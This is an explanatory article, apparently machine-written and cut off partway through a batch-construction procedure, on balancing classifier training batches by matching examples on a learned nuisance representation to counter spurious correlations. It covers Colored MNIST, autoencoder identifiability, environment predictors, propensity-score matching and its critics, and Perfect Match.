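# Balancing training batches by matching examples on a nuisance representation: methods and limits

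## Spurious correlations and the aim of balancing

Balancing by matching is a way of choosing training examples for a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. These examples often contain spurious correlations, in which some circumstance accompanies a class in the collected data but need not accompany it elsewhere. The method pairs each example with one from a different class that shares the circumstance, so that the circumstance no longer helps predict the class within the training data. The idea predates deep learning and comes from observational studies, in which statisticians compare treated patients with similar untreated patients.

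### Cows on grass, camels on sand

In a collection of photographs of cows and camels, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, because that is where people photograph them. The *label* is the animal and the *input* is the photograph. The background is the *nuisance*, a factor that affects the input and is correlated with the label in training, but whose relation to the label can change later. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses this example in a thought experiment. The imagined network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it could reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

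At each training step, the program draws a random *batch* of, say, 64 photographs, computes the loss (a number for how wrong the current predictions are) and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower it. Over many batches this minimizes the average loss on the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the classifier and ℓ the loss. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or here simply "ordinary training". The formula does not distinguish the animal from the ground it stands on. If nine cows in ten stand on grass and nine camels in ten on sand, a random batch with 32 of each has about 29 cows on grass and 29 camels on sand, so the rule "grass means cow" gets roughly 58 of the 64 right.

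Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation *spurious* when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The link between cows and grass can therefore be real (cows do eat grass) and still count as spurious. Detecting a spurious correlation takes more than one *environment*, a data source with its own relation between nuisance and label. In their example, 80% of the cows from one country and 90% of the cows from another stand in pastures, and that small difference is evidence that the background is unreliable.

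Write y for the label, z for the nuisance, x for the input and e for the environment. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, describe every environment by one recipe:

pᵉ(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) · pᵉ(z | y) · pᵉ(y)

Read from right to left, the factors describe drawing an animal, then a background given the animal, and then a photograph given both. The superscript e marks the factors that may differ between environments. The factor for the photograph has no superscript because a cow on sand looks the same in every country, and only the frequency of cows on sand varies.

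Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, call the damaging change *correlation shift*. Their definition holds the label frequencies and the labelling rule fixed between a training environment S and a test environment T. Correlation shift then exists if

Σ over y of ∫ | pˢ(z | y) − pᵀ(z | y) | dz ≠ 0

where z ranges over nuisance values that occur in both environments. The proviso matters, because it keeps out a different trouble, diversity shift, in which the test data come in a style that the training data lack. No rearrangement of the training photographs can supply a background that nobody photographed.

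Real data tend to mix the two. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), whose *Recognition in Terra Incognita* is the source of the cows-on-beaches example, trained a network on images from ten wildlife camera traps. It misclassified 19% of new images from the same locations and 41% of images from other locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly. Presumably some of the nuisance (the light, the viewpoint, the camera) remains after cropping.

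Much larger training sets have not solved the problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that relate images to text, on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird cut-outs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Without further training, the models classified 72 to 75% of the pictures correctly on average, but only about 51% in the combination of bird and background where each did worst. This lower figure is the *worst-group accuracy*, the usual measure in this field. With two classes, 51% is close to chance.

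Spurious cues are also more varied than image backgrounds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation that mislead models answering questions about images, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. All 15 models they tested scored below chance on the original 124 questions. However, they had selected those questions from GPT-4o's mistakes, so low scores were to be expected, and the benchmark is better evidence of how varied spurious correlations are than of how often they occur.

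### The balanced distribution

The remedy is to train on data in which the background is uninformative. Wang and colleagues define a *balanced distribution* as

pᴮ(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) · pᴮ(z) · pᴮ(y)

with all labels equally frequent. Compared with the earlier recipe, the draw of the nuisance no longer depends on the label, and the way the two together produce the input stays as it was. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, work with a close relative, the nuisance-randomized distribution, which keeps the training frequencies of labels and backgrounds and removes only the link between them. Their results do not depend on which background frequencies one picks, so long as every background keeps some probability. Label frequencies deserve more care: a model trained on equal numbers of sick and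 healthy patients will overstate the probability of a rare disease until somebody corrects its output.

Because p(x | y, z) is unchanged, the balanced distribution is one of the possible environments. One could collect data from it by photographing every animal on both kinds of ground. If the training data contain some examples of each combination of animal and ground, a condition called *overlap*, one can weight those examples instead. Puli and colleagues give each example a weight of p(y)/p(y | z). If the two animals are equally common, the weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a cow on grass and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a cow on sand. With these weights, the four combinations count equally.

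On balanced data, the rule "grass means cow" is no better than guessing, so any real reduction in the loss has to come from features of the animal, such as the hump, the horns and the shape of the legs. These are *stable features*, parts of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Balancing is meant to make the trained model ignore everything else. According to Puli and colleagues, if each part of the input reflects either the label or the nuisance and never a blend of the two, the best predictor on balanced data does not vary with the nuisance parts. Blended parts can make this fail even when the data is perfectly balanced.

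### Colored MNIST

The standard test bed makes the conflict between nuisance and stable feature as stark as possible. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with a false cue, Colored MNIST. They construct each example as follows:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
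2. With probability 0.25, a random draw flips that label. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. A second draw starts from the final label and flips it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. If the outcome is 1 the digit is red, if 0 green.

Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Digit shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases throughout. These rates are also the accuracies of predicting the label from each cue alone. The last column adds a balanced version, in which colour and label are independent.

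| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The ceiling of 75% comes from the second step. A model that ignores colour can at best recognize every digit and recover the preliminary label, and nothing in the shape indicates whether the flip took place. It will be wrong on the flipped quarter. Colour does carry information about the flip, since it follows the final label, and this is why a model can score above 75% in training only by using colour or by memorizing individual images. (At test a model that somehow knew to reverse the colours would reach 90%, so 75% is the limit for colour-blind models only.)

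A model that uses both shape and colour can still base every prediction on colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. Across two pooled training environments of equal size, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time. Colour and shape indicate different labels in 32.5% of the images, and colour is right in about 65% of those. So the most accurate rule always predicts the label that colour indicates, and shape can change only the model's confidence.

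Real networks come close to this. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The training score is above the 85% that colour alone would give, which suggests some memorizing. The test score is also above the 10% expected from colour alone, so shape probably affected a few predictions. The same kind of network, given only greyscale images, scored 73.0% at test.

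Colored MNIST is atypical in that its stable feature is the weaker predictor. A cow's shape, by contrast, identifies it almost perfectly, so a network should not, in principle, need the background. Networks rely on backgrounds anyway because they learn easy cues early in training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) show this with a small synthetic problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One feature separates the two classes almost without error, while a second has a correlation of only 0.8 with the label but a scale four times as large, which makes it faster to learn. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on the second feature and fit the exceptions by memorizing their random noise.

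### Why counting groups is not enough

When the nuisance takes two or three recorded values, balancing does not require matching. It is enough to sort the examples into *groups*, one for each combination of label and nuisance value, and make the groups equal in size. Idrissi and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the nuisance is the person's sex. The training data contain 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 other women and 66,874 other men. Cutting every group to 1,387 leaves 5,548 of 162,770 pictures, about 3%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.6%.

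Discarding the surplus examples from larger groups raised the average over four benchmarks from 73.5% with ordinary training to 78.8%. Group DRO, a more elaborate method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss, reached 80.5%, but its lead came from a single text benchmark. Drawing examples from small groups more often did about as well as discarding the surplus (78.4%), but in the synthetic problem it worked only when training stopped at the right moment.

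Balancing can fail even in this easy case. *When More is Less* (2023) reports experiments on data from two hospitals, with the hospital as the nuisance. Equalizing disease prevalence between the hospitals often improved worst-group performance, but not always. The data lost in balancing explain some of the failures, since balancing helped more consistently when the compared training sets were the same size.

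The larger difficulty is that a background varies in many ways, including the ground, the weather, the season, the distance and the camera, rather than taking one of two values. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, described the same obstacle for medical comparisons, where P yes-or-no variables yield 2^P subclasses, most of which will not contain both treated and untreated patients. Seventeen yes-or-no properties and two labels make 262,144 groups, more than the number of pictures in CelebA. If the nuisance is a list of continuous measurements, practically every photograph has a unique value.

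At that point both recipes fail without an obvious sign. Every occupied group holds one example, so there is nothing to trim, and the data look balanced by the count of occupied groups even though the correlation is fully intact. Each example is also the only one with its exact nuisance value, so the observed share of its label at that value is 1, and the weight p(y)/p(y | z) reduces to p(y). If the classes are equally frequent, every example then gets the same weight, as in ordinary training. Rosenbaum and Rubin noticed that these observed shares are nearly always 0 or 1 unless the variable takes few values, and concluded that some modelling is unavoidable.

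Coarser groups also have drawbacks. Someone has to supply the group labels. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), the small groups also contain too few examples to represent the variety within them, and each additional spurious correlation makes this shortage worse.

Balancing one property at a time avoids the tiny groups but leaves correlations behind. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced for single words, since each of the four occurs once with either label, but a model can still memorize the pairs and misclassify "not very good". Balancing every combination of words leaves no learnable signal, and Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that language offers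 a workable middle ground. Photographs of animals are an easier case because the pasture isn't part of the cow, but a person or a method still has to separate nuisance features from stable ones before balancing starts.

Matching requires nuisance values to be similar, not identical. No two pastures are the same, but an image of a cow in one pasture and an image of a camel in a similar one differ mainly in the animal. To build a batch, Li and colleagues search the training set for a camel on a similar background for each cow, and a cow for each camel. They judge similarity by a representation of the background that a network has learned from the data. The example drawn first is the *anchor*, the one found for it is its *partner*, and anchors and partners together form a *balanced batch*. The procedure needs a measure of distance and a partner close enough to be useful, but it doesn't need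 a list of groups.

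## Learning a representation of the nuisance

To match photographs by background, a program needs a nuisance representation, which is a vector computed from each image that describes its background. The vector has to encode every property whose relation to the label changes between environments, because matching can balance only the properties it encodes. It also has to leave out the stable feature, such as the hump that distinguishes camels from cows. If the vector encoded the hump, every camel would be far from every cow, and the closest match for a given cow would be an oddly shaped camel rather than one on similar ground.

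Each demand is trivial to meet alone. A constant vector contains no information about the animal or the background, while the full image contains information about both. The learned vector may still predict the label, since grass predicts cows in the training data, but it should contain nothing about the animal beyond what the background supplies.

### Reconstructing the image from a label and a code

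Wang and colleagues use a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses each image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Both networks also receive the label. When the decoder receives the label "camel", the code can describe the rest of the image, such as the ground and the light.

The model assumes that images arise as

x = f(y, z) + ε

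where z is a code of n numbers, ε is random noise and f is the same function in every environment. Wang and colleagues assume that f is injective, meaning that no two combinations of label and code produce the same noise-free image. The environment enters only through the *prior*, the distribution of codes for a given label and environment:

pᵉ(z | y) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Wᵢᵉ(y)] · exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) · λᵢⱼᵉ(y) )

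The product over i means the n coordinates are independent once the label and the environment are fixed. Each coordinate has k *sufficient statistics* T, which are functions of its value, and k parameters λ, which depend on the label and the environment. Q is a fixed factor, and W makes the probabilities sum to one. A normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). Fixing the variance at 1 leaves k = 1, with statistic z and parameter μ. For example, a coordinate for greenness might have a higher mean for cows than for camels, with a wider gap in one country than in the other.

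For each image the encoder outputs a distribution q over codes. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the images, averaged over the environments:

log pᵉ(x | y) ≥ E[ log p(x | z, y) ] − KL( qᵉ(z | x, y) ‖ pᵉ(z | y) )

The expectation is over codes drawn from q. With normal noise of variance 1, the first term is minus half the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, plus a constant. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution differs from the prior for that label and environment. Training fits the encoder, decoder and prior together.

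A good fit does not show that the code is the true nuisance. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. If the prior is the same round normal distribution for every image, one can rotate all the codes and have the decoder undo the rotation without changing the distribution of codes or images. No amount of data can then distinguish the two versions. A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines its parameters, and this one is not. Khemakhem and colleagues instead use a prior that depends on another observed variable, such as a time index or a class label. A rotation that leaves the prior unchanged for one value of that variable will usually change it for others.

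Wang and colleagues use the label and the environment together for this purpose. Apart from technical conditions on the noise and the statistics, their theorem requires nk + 1 distinct label-environment pairs for which the nk × nk matrix

L = ( λᵉ¹(y₁) − λᵉ⁰(y₀), λᵉ²(y₂) − λᵉ⁰(y₀), … )

is invertible. The conclusion is that any two parameter settings with an equally perfect fit have codes z and z′ related by T(z) = A·T′(z′) + c, with one invertible matrix A and one vector c for all images. Such a map preserves exact matches, though it can change which of two codes is nearer to a third.

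The number nk + 1 comes from solving a system of linear equations. For a given image, subtracting the log-density under one label-environment pair from the log-density under another cancels the terms that depend only on the image and leaves a linear equation in the nk unknown statistics T(z). One reference pair and nk further pairs give nk equations, which have a unique solution if the columns of L are linearly independent. Linear independence is enough, although Wang and colleagues explain the condition by saying that the columns "need to be orthogonal to each other". For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not orthogonal but still form an invertible matrix.

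With m classes and |E| training environments there are m|E| pairs, so the theorem allows nk to be at most m|E| − 1. The table gives this limit for some of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, each with one environment held out for testing.

| Dataset | Classes | Training environments | Pairs | Largest n for k = 2 | n in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 (with k = 1) |
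| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 7 | 3 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 65 | 3 | 195 | 97 | 64 |

For Colored MNIST, Wang and colleagues fixed the variances, which allows three dimensions instead of one. For large photographs, they capped the code at 64 numbers. Seven numbers is not much for representing the backgrounds in VLCS, where each image has 150,528 colour values, and they also consider it insufficient.

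The published proof has a gap, however, which affects the comparison between classes that matching depends on. Subtracting two equations is valid only if the image has the same code in both. This holds in the model of Khemakhem and colleagues because their decoder uses only the code. The decoder of Wang and colleagues also uses the label. Since f is injective, no noise-free image can come from two labels, so an equation for cows and an equation for camels never concern the same image.

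A counterexample shows that the theorem fails as stated. Suppose a model fits the data perfectly with a single number for greenness. A second model reverses the sign of that number for camels only, reverses the camels' prior in every environment to match, and has its decoder undo the reversal when the label is "camel". The images have exactly the same distribution under both models, but no single A and c connects the old codes to the new ones, since cows need A = 1 and camels need A = −1. Matching on the new codes could then pair a cow on grass with a camel on sand. A model that added 100 to every camel's code instead would fit equally well, and its codes alone would reveal the label.

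Within one class the argument does hold, but there only the environments supply equations. The guarantee then takes nk + 1 environments, however many classes there are. With k = 2, the three training environments of VLCS or OfficeHome cover one dimension, not seven or 97. (By the published count even a single environment with 65 classes would allow 32 dimensions, although one could then rotate the codes of each class separately.)

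In practice, a single decoder network is used for all the classes, and it probably learns aligned codes more easily than reversed ones. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this on Colored MNIST by decoding an image's code once with label 0 and once with label 1. The colour and some of the style stayed the same, while the shape changed to a similar-looking digit of the requested class. The codes of the two classes seem to have been aligned here, but the training bound does not enforce this for photographs.

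Even where the theory applies, its conditions can't be fully met in practice. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), identifiability for this family of autoencoders requires an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of codes, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained networks with three plain layers of 1,024 units on PACS, which has 9,991 images.

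Reconstruction also rewards encoding information other than the nuisance to some extent. To reconstruct an image of a cow in a pasture, the decoder needs the cow's pose and coat pattern as well as the pasture, and these compete for the few available dimensions. The code may even capture the stable feature. In Colored MNIST, labels are flipped at random, so the label does not determine the digit's shape, and the code must encode the shape for the reconstruction to be accurate.

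### Predicting the environment

Li and colleagues drop reconstruction. Their *extractor* G turns an image into a vector, and a *discriminator* D takes that vector and the label and outputs a probability for each training environment. Both networks learn by minimizing

E[ CE( D(G(x), y), e ) ]

where CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability that D gives to the correct environment e. After training, only the extractor remains in use, and its output serves as the nuisance representation.

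The justification assumes that the background depends on both the environment and the label. The *Markov blanket* of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else uninformative about it. For the environment, this set consists of the background and the label. Once we know that a photograph shows a cow on grass, the shape of the horns doesn't help us further in guessing the country. The discriminator already has the label, so the extractor can usefully add only the background.

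Colored MNIST shows why the discriminator needs the label. About half the images are red in both environments, so colour alone doesn't help predict the environment. Colour and label together help a little, because they agree in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other. If they agree, the image comes from the 90% environment with probability 0.9/1.7, or 53%, and if they disagree, it comes from the 80% environment with probability 0.2/0.3, or 67%. Always choosing the more likely environment is right 55% of the time.

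Without the label, the networks would have to use the digit's shape in its place. Shape and colour agree in 65% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other, so the best possible accuracy would be 52.5%, and the extractor would have to encode shape as well as colour to reach it. Supplying the true label makes shape redundant, so encoding it no longer improves accuracy.

The vector can still contain redundant information. The loss is the same whether the extractor outputs colour alone or colour and shape, because the discriminator can ignore the extra information and no term in the formula penalizes it. Because the signal is so weak (55% against 50% for guessing), the networks could also lower their training loss by memorizing which image came from which environment, and they could use any feature to do this, including stable ones.

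The extractor can also miss part of the nuisance. Training rewards it for recording a property only if that property helps to tell the training environments apart. Suppose most cows stand in sunshine and most camels in haze, in the same proportions in both countries. The weather then predicts the animal but not the country, so the extractor can ignore the weather, even though its correlation with the animal may well break in a third country. An autoencoder with enough dimensions would record the weather.

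*Domain-adversarial training*, an older family of methods, uses similar networks for the opposite purpose, to remove information about the environment from the features the classifier uses. The extractor learns to raise the discriminator's error, which sets the two networks against each other in a minimax problem. Li and colleagues keep the environment information and train both networks to lower the same loss, which they describe as easier to optimize and more stable.

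Li and colleagues checked the result on two selections of CelebA portraits. The labels were the absence of a beard in one and smiling in the other, and the nuisances were hats and neckties, respectively. They projected the vectors onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together, and portraits with the same nuisance value formed clusters. This is decent evidence that the vectors capture hats and neckties, but not that they leave out beards and smiles. Testing that for beards would require checking whether the vectors still predict the beard among people who all wear hats.

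### Specifying the nuisance by hand

Sometimes a person can identify which part of the input carries the nuisance. For pictures of birds on land or water, Puli and colleagues used a 14-pixel border of each 224 × 224 image, which makes up 23% of the picture. For 32 × 32 chest X-rays, they used a four-pixel border. This border lies outside the lungs and contains no physiological sign of pneumonia, but it contains traces of the scanner and the hospital's procedures. For their version of Colored MNIST, they used only the most intense pixel, which gives the digit's colour.

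The frame of a bird picture still contains more than 35,000 colour values, and two similar shorelines can differ in nearly all of them. Puli and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the label from the frame alone. Its output, an estimate of p(y | z), is the *propensity score*. They use it to weight the examples, but it is a short vector of probabilities, so it could also be used to match them.

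If the network memorized the frames, the weights would have no effect, as when every nuisance value is unique. Puli and colleagues avoid this by *cross-fitting*. They split the data into several parts and compute the probabilities for each part with a network trained on the others.

Choosing these pixels directly excludes the stable feature, provided that no wing extends into the border. However, the pixels may not capture the whole nuisance. A scanner alters the entire X-ray, and the border shows only some of its effects. Puli and colleagues therefore call the non-lung pixels a nuisance and do not claim that they are the only one.

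In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) instead specify how to destroy the stable feature. Cutting a picture into patches and shuffling them breaks up the outline of the bird but leaves the colour and texture of the water. If a model can still predict the label from shuffled pictures better than chance, it must be using the nuisance. For text, they shuffle short runs of words. The patch size needs careful choice because a small beak can survive inside one patch, while shuffling single pixels would destroy much of the background as well.

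They also bound the error from an imperfect corruption. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the label probabilities given the corrupted image and those given the true nuisance. Let m be a bound on the root-mean-square of 1/p(y | corrupted image), with both averages taken over the nuisance-randomized distribution. Weighting the data by the corrupted images gives a distribution that differs from the nuisance-randomized one by at most mε in total absolute difference of probability. So the corrupted image need not preserve the background in detail, as long as it predicts the label about as well as the background does. The bound is weaker when some combinations of label and background are rare, because small probabilities make m large.

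### Why the data need side information

The autoencoder and the environment predictor both need environment labels, and the autoencoder also needs many classes (or many environments, according to the part of the proof that holds). Frames and shuffled patches work with data from a single source, but someone has to know where the nuisance is or what the stable feature looks like. Several proofs show that it is impossible in general to find the nuisance from images and labels alone.

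The simplest example, in *Nuisances via Negativa*, uses two-bit inputs. In one possible world, the first bit is the stable feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the second bit is the nuisance and agrees at a rate ρ that varies across environments. In the other world, the two bits swap roles. If ρ is 0.9 in the training environment, both worlds produce exactly the same training data.

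Of the 16 rules for predicting the label from two bits, only "follow the first bit" beats guessing at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 in the first world. In the second world, that rule is always wrong when ρ = 0. Puli and colleagues conclude that for every learning algorithm there is a world in which it does no better than guessing in some environment, although a rule with 90% accuracy in all environments exists. Neither more data from the same source nor a larger network would help.

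Pooling several environments without recording which example came from where does not help either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two explanations of the same pooled data, one of which is Colored MNIST:

| Agreement with the label | If shape is stable | If colour is stable | Pooled data in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% in both environments | 80% and 70% | 75% |
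| Colour | 80% and 90% | 85% in both environments | 85% |

Lin and colleagues also built the second version and tested EIIL, which infers the environments from the predictions of an ordinarily trained model. Its test accuracy was 67.2% when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was stable. EIIL works on Colored MNIST because it assumes that the feature an ordinary model relies on is the spurious one. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with Colored MNIST, was given the true environment labels and scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases, respectively.

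The side information can be as simple as when or where each picture was taken, as Lin and colleagues propose. They use it to learn a grouping of the examples, choosing the groups across which the relation between features and label varies most. Such groups could presumably replace environment labels in Li and colleagues' extractor, if the nuisance varies with time or place.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that several candidates for the stable feature can be compatible with the same data, even when the data come from several labelled environments. Whether the stable feature can be identified depends on how the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study this dependence in a linear model with normally distributed features. They define a separation γ, which in the simplest case is the largest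 difference between two environments in the average value of any one spurious feature. If γ is zero, the stable part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. If γ is positive and the environments differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ² in the case they analyse most closely, so halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed.

Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which the data do determine the stable feature but finding it may take too long. An exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can succeed if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This result concerns worst cases, so it provides little evidence about typical photographs.

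The condition on directions matters more in practice. Environments can differ greatly in one spurious feature and barely in another, and the averages of two environments differ along only one direction. If one country's pictures of cows have both more grass and more rain than another's, comparing the two countries can't separate the effect of grass from that of rain, and a third country with a different combination is needed.

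## Choosing partners and building the batch

Once every photograph has a nuisance representation, a program can search for partners. Matching comes from observational studies, where nobody assigns treatments at random. The treated patients may be older or sicker than the untreated, and a plain comparison would then mix the effect of the drug with the effect of age. In 1983 Rosenbaum and Rubin proposed comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same *balancing score*. This is a number or vector computed from a patient's recorded characteristics so that, among patients with the same score, those characteristics no longer indicate who received the drug.

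Wang and colleagues apply the idea to images by treating the label as the treatment, the nuisance as the patient's characteristics (the *covariate*) and the photograph as the outcome. A doctor wants to learn how the treatment changes the outcome, whereas a classifier infers the treatment from the outcome, but both tasks need data in which the covariate does not predict the treatment.

### Balancing scores

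A function b of the nuisance is a balancing score if the label and the nuisance are independent once b(z) is fixed. The nuisance itself qualifies trivially, since nothing about the background remains unknown once we know the exact background. Much less information can be enough. For m classes, the propensity score is the vector

s(z) = ( p(y = 1 | z), …, p(y = m | z) )

and it is a balancing score even though very different backgrounds can share it. In this invented collection of 1,000 photographs, pasture and snow do:

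| Background | Cows | Camels | Propensity score (share of cows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 360 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Snow | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Dirt road | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Dunes | 40 | 360 | 0.1 |

Matching on the score may pair a cow in a pasture with a camel in snow, but the differences in ground cancel out over many pairs. Of the 450 cows with a score of 0.9, 80% stand in pastures and 20% in snow, and the 50 camels with that score are split the same way. If each of these 500 animals gets a partner of the other species, drawn at random from those with the same score, the expected result is 400 cows and 400 camels in pastures and 100 of each in snow.

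Wang and colleagues extend a theorem of Rosenbaum and Rubin to any number of classes. The theorem states that b is a balancing score exactly when one can compute s(z) from b(z). The propensity score is therefore the coarsest balancing score and the nuisance itself the finest. If b determines s, all backgrounds with the same b have the same label probabilities, so knowing the particular background gives no further information about the label. If b instead gives the same value to two backgrounds with different propensity scores, knowing which one is in the picture still changes the probability of some label. For example, if b merged the table's pastures and dirt roads, 88% of the cows in the merged group but only 44% of the camels would stand in pastures.

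Wang and colleagues obtain the score from their autoencoder. Its prior already gives the distribution of codes for each label and environment, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

pᵉ(y | z) = pᵉ(z | y) · pᵉ(y) / Σᵢ pᵉ(z | i) · pᵉ(i)

Suppose the code is a single number for greenness, normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the two animals are equally common. The formula then simplifies to p(cow | z) = 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), and a photograph with a greenness of 1.1 has a score of 0.9. A second, independent coordinate for brightness cancels out if its distribution is the same for both animals. Two pictures can then match even if they differ greatly in brightness, which makes close partners easier to find. But if brightness has the same two means as greenness, the score depends only on their sum, so a green, dark scene can get the same score as a brown,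 bright one.

With two classes, the score amounts to one number. The saving shrinks as the number of classes m grows, because m probabilities that sum to 1 contain m − 1 free numbers. OfficeHome has 65 classes, so the score has 64 free numbers, as many as the code that Wang and colleagues used for this dataset.

### The objection to propensity scores

In a well-known paper, *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen (2019) criticize matching that allows pairs such as the cow in the pasture and the camel in the snow. People with identical covariates have the same propensity score, but people with the same score can have quite different covariates. King and Nielsen compare two kinds of experiment to explain what this loses. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher pairs identical people and treats one member of each pair, so the covariates are exactly equal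 in the two groups. In a completely randomized experiment, the researcher tosses a coin for each person, and the groups agree only on average. Matching on the score can at best reproduce the randomized experiment, while matching on the covariates can approach the blocked one.

King and Nielsen illustrated this by removing people one at a time, worst matches first, from 1,000 simulated data sets. Each data set contained 50 people in nearly identical pairs, 50 people with randomly assigned treatment, and 50 untreated people who resembled nobody in the treated group. Matching on covariates removed the 50 unmatchable people first, the randomized people next and the pairs last, which is the right order. Matching on the score also removed the unmatchable people first, but then removed the randomized people and the pairs in a mixed order.

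Their more surprising claim is that score matching can make the groups less alike. Researchers usually discard people who have no close match. Once the remaining scores are about equal, they no longer help decide whom to discard, so the choice becomes more or less random. Suppose a man and a woman received the treatment and another man and woman did not, so that the groups are perfectly balanced. Half the time, deleting one person at random from each group leaves a man to compare with a woman, which is complete imbalance. King and Nielsen found that discarding more people by score made balance worse in two published studies, and found similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished data sets.

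They also write that score matching does less harm if a very large sample remains after matching, and that it helps most when the original groups are very different. Both conditions are common in image classification. They exempt other uses of the score, such as weighting, so their objection does not apply to the weights of Puli and colleagues.

The batch methods below avoid the harm from random deletion because they delete nothing. Every photograph can serve as an anchor, and the same partner can serve many anchors. A rule that rejected pairs with distant partners would bring the problem back. The loss of precision does carry over to these methods. Suppose a batch has 32 cows and 32 camels, all with a score of 0.9, and their backgrounds are drawn independently from the 80–20 mix in the table. The share of snow among the cows will typically differ from the share among the camels by around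 10 percentage points. The sign of this difference varies from batch to batch, so it adds noise to training but doesn't consistently link snow to either animal.

Matching on the nuisance representation itself avoids such pairs, but the distances then depend on how its coordinates are scaled. King and Nielsen insist that researchers scale each variable by its importance, because otherwise a trivial difference can count as much as a serious one. In a learned representation, training sets the scales, and they may not reflect importance. If half the coordinates describe clouds that have no relation to the animal, the nearest neighbour may have similar clouds but different ground. The propensity score ignores the clouds if the model behind it is accurate.

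### Perfect Match

*Perfect Match* (Schwab, Linhardt and Karlen, 2018) is the earlier use of matching inside training batches. It trains a network to predict a person's response to each of k treatments from data that record each person's response to only one. For each example in a random batch, it adds the closest training example by propensity score from each of the other k − 1 treatment groups. A batch of B examples grows to B × k, with equal numbers for every treatment.

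Schwab and colleagues recommend matching on the propensity score when the covariates are high-dimensional, and on the covariates themselves when they are low-dimensional, since a separate model of the treatment is then unnecessary. In their tests on two datasets, the errors from the two methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On data about 747 children with 25 covariates, the error in the estimated treatment effects was 0.84 with the score and 0.81 with the covariates. On 5,000 news articles with 16 simulated "treatments" (the devices on which people read them), the error was 20.24 with the score and 20.67 with a 50-number summary of the word counts.

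These results are some evidence against a strong form of King and Nielsen's objection, at least for batches, but they also fit its central point about discarding data. When Schwab and colleagues used the same matching routine to shrink the whole training set before training, the error for the children rose from 0.84 to 2.36. They think matching within batches works better because it makes training less noisy, which makes it easier to pick a good version of the network. However, the outcomes in both data sets were simulated, and word counts are a much simpler covariate than the background of a photograph.

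### Drawing a label, then a partner

Wang and colleagues take this procedure from treatments to class labels and make the number of partners adjustable. They choose a number a between 1 and m − 1 and build each batch as follows:

1. In each training environment, draw B anchors at random.
2. For an anchor with label y, draw a different labels at random from the other m − 1, each with equal probability and none twice.
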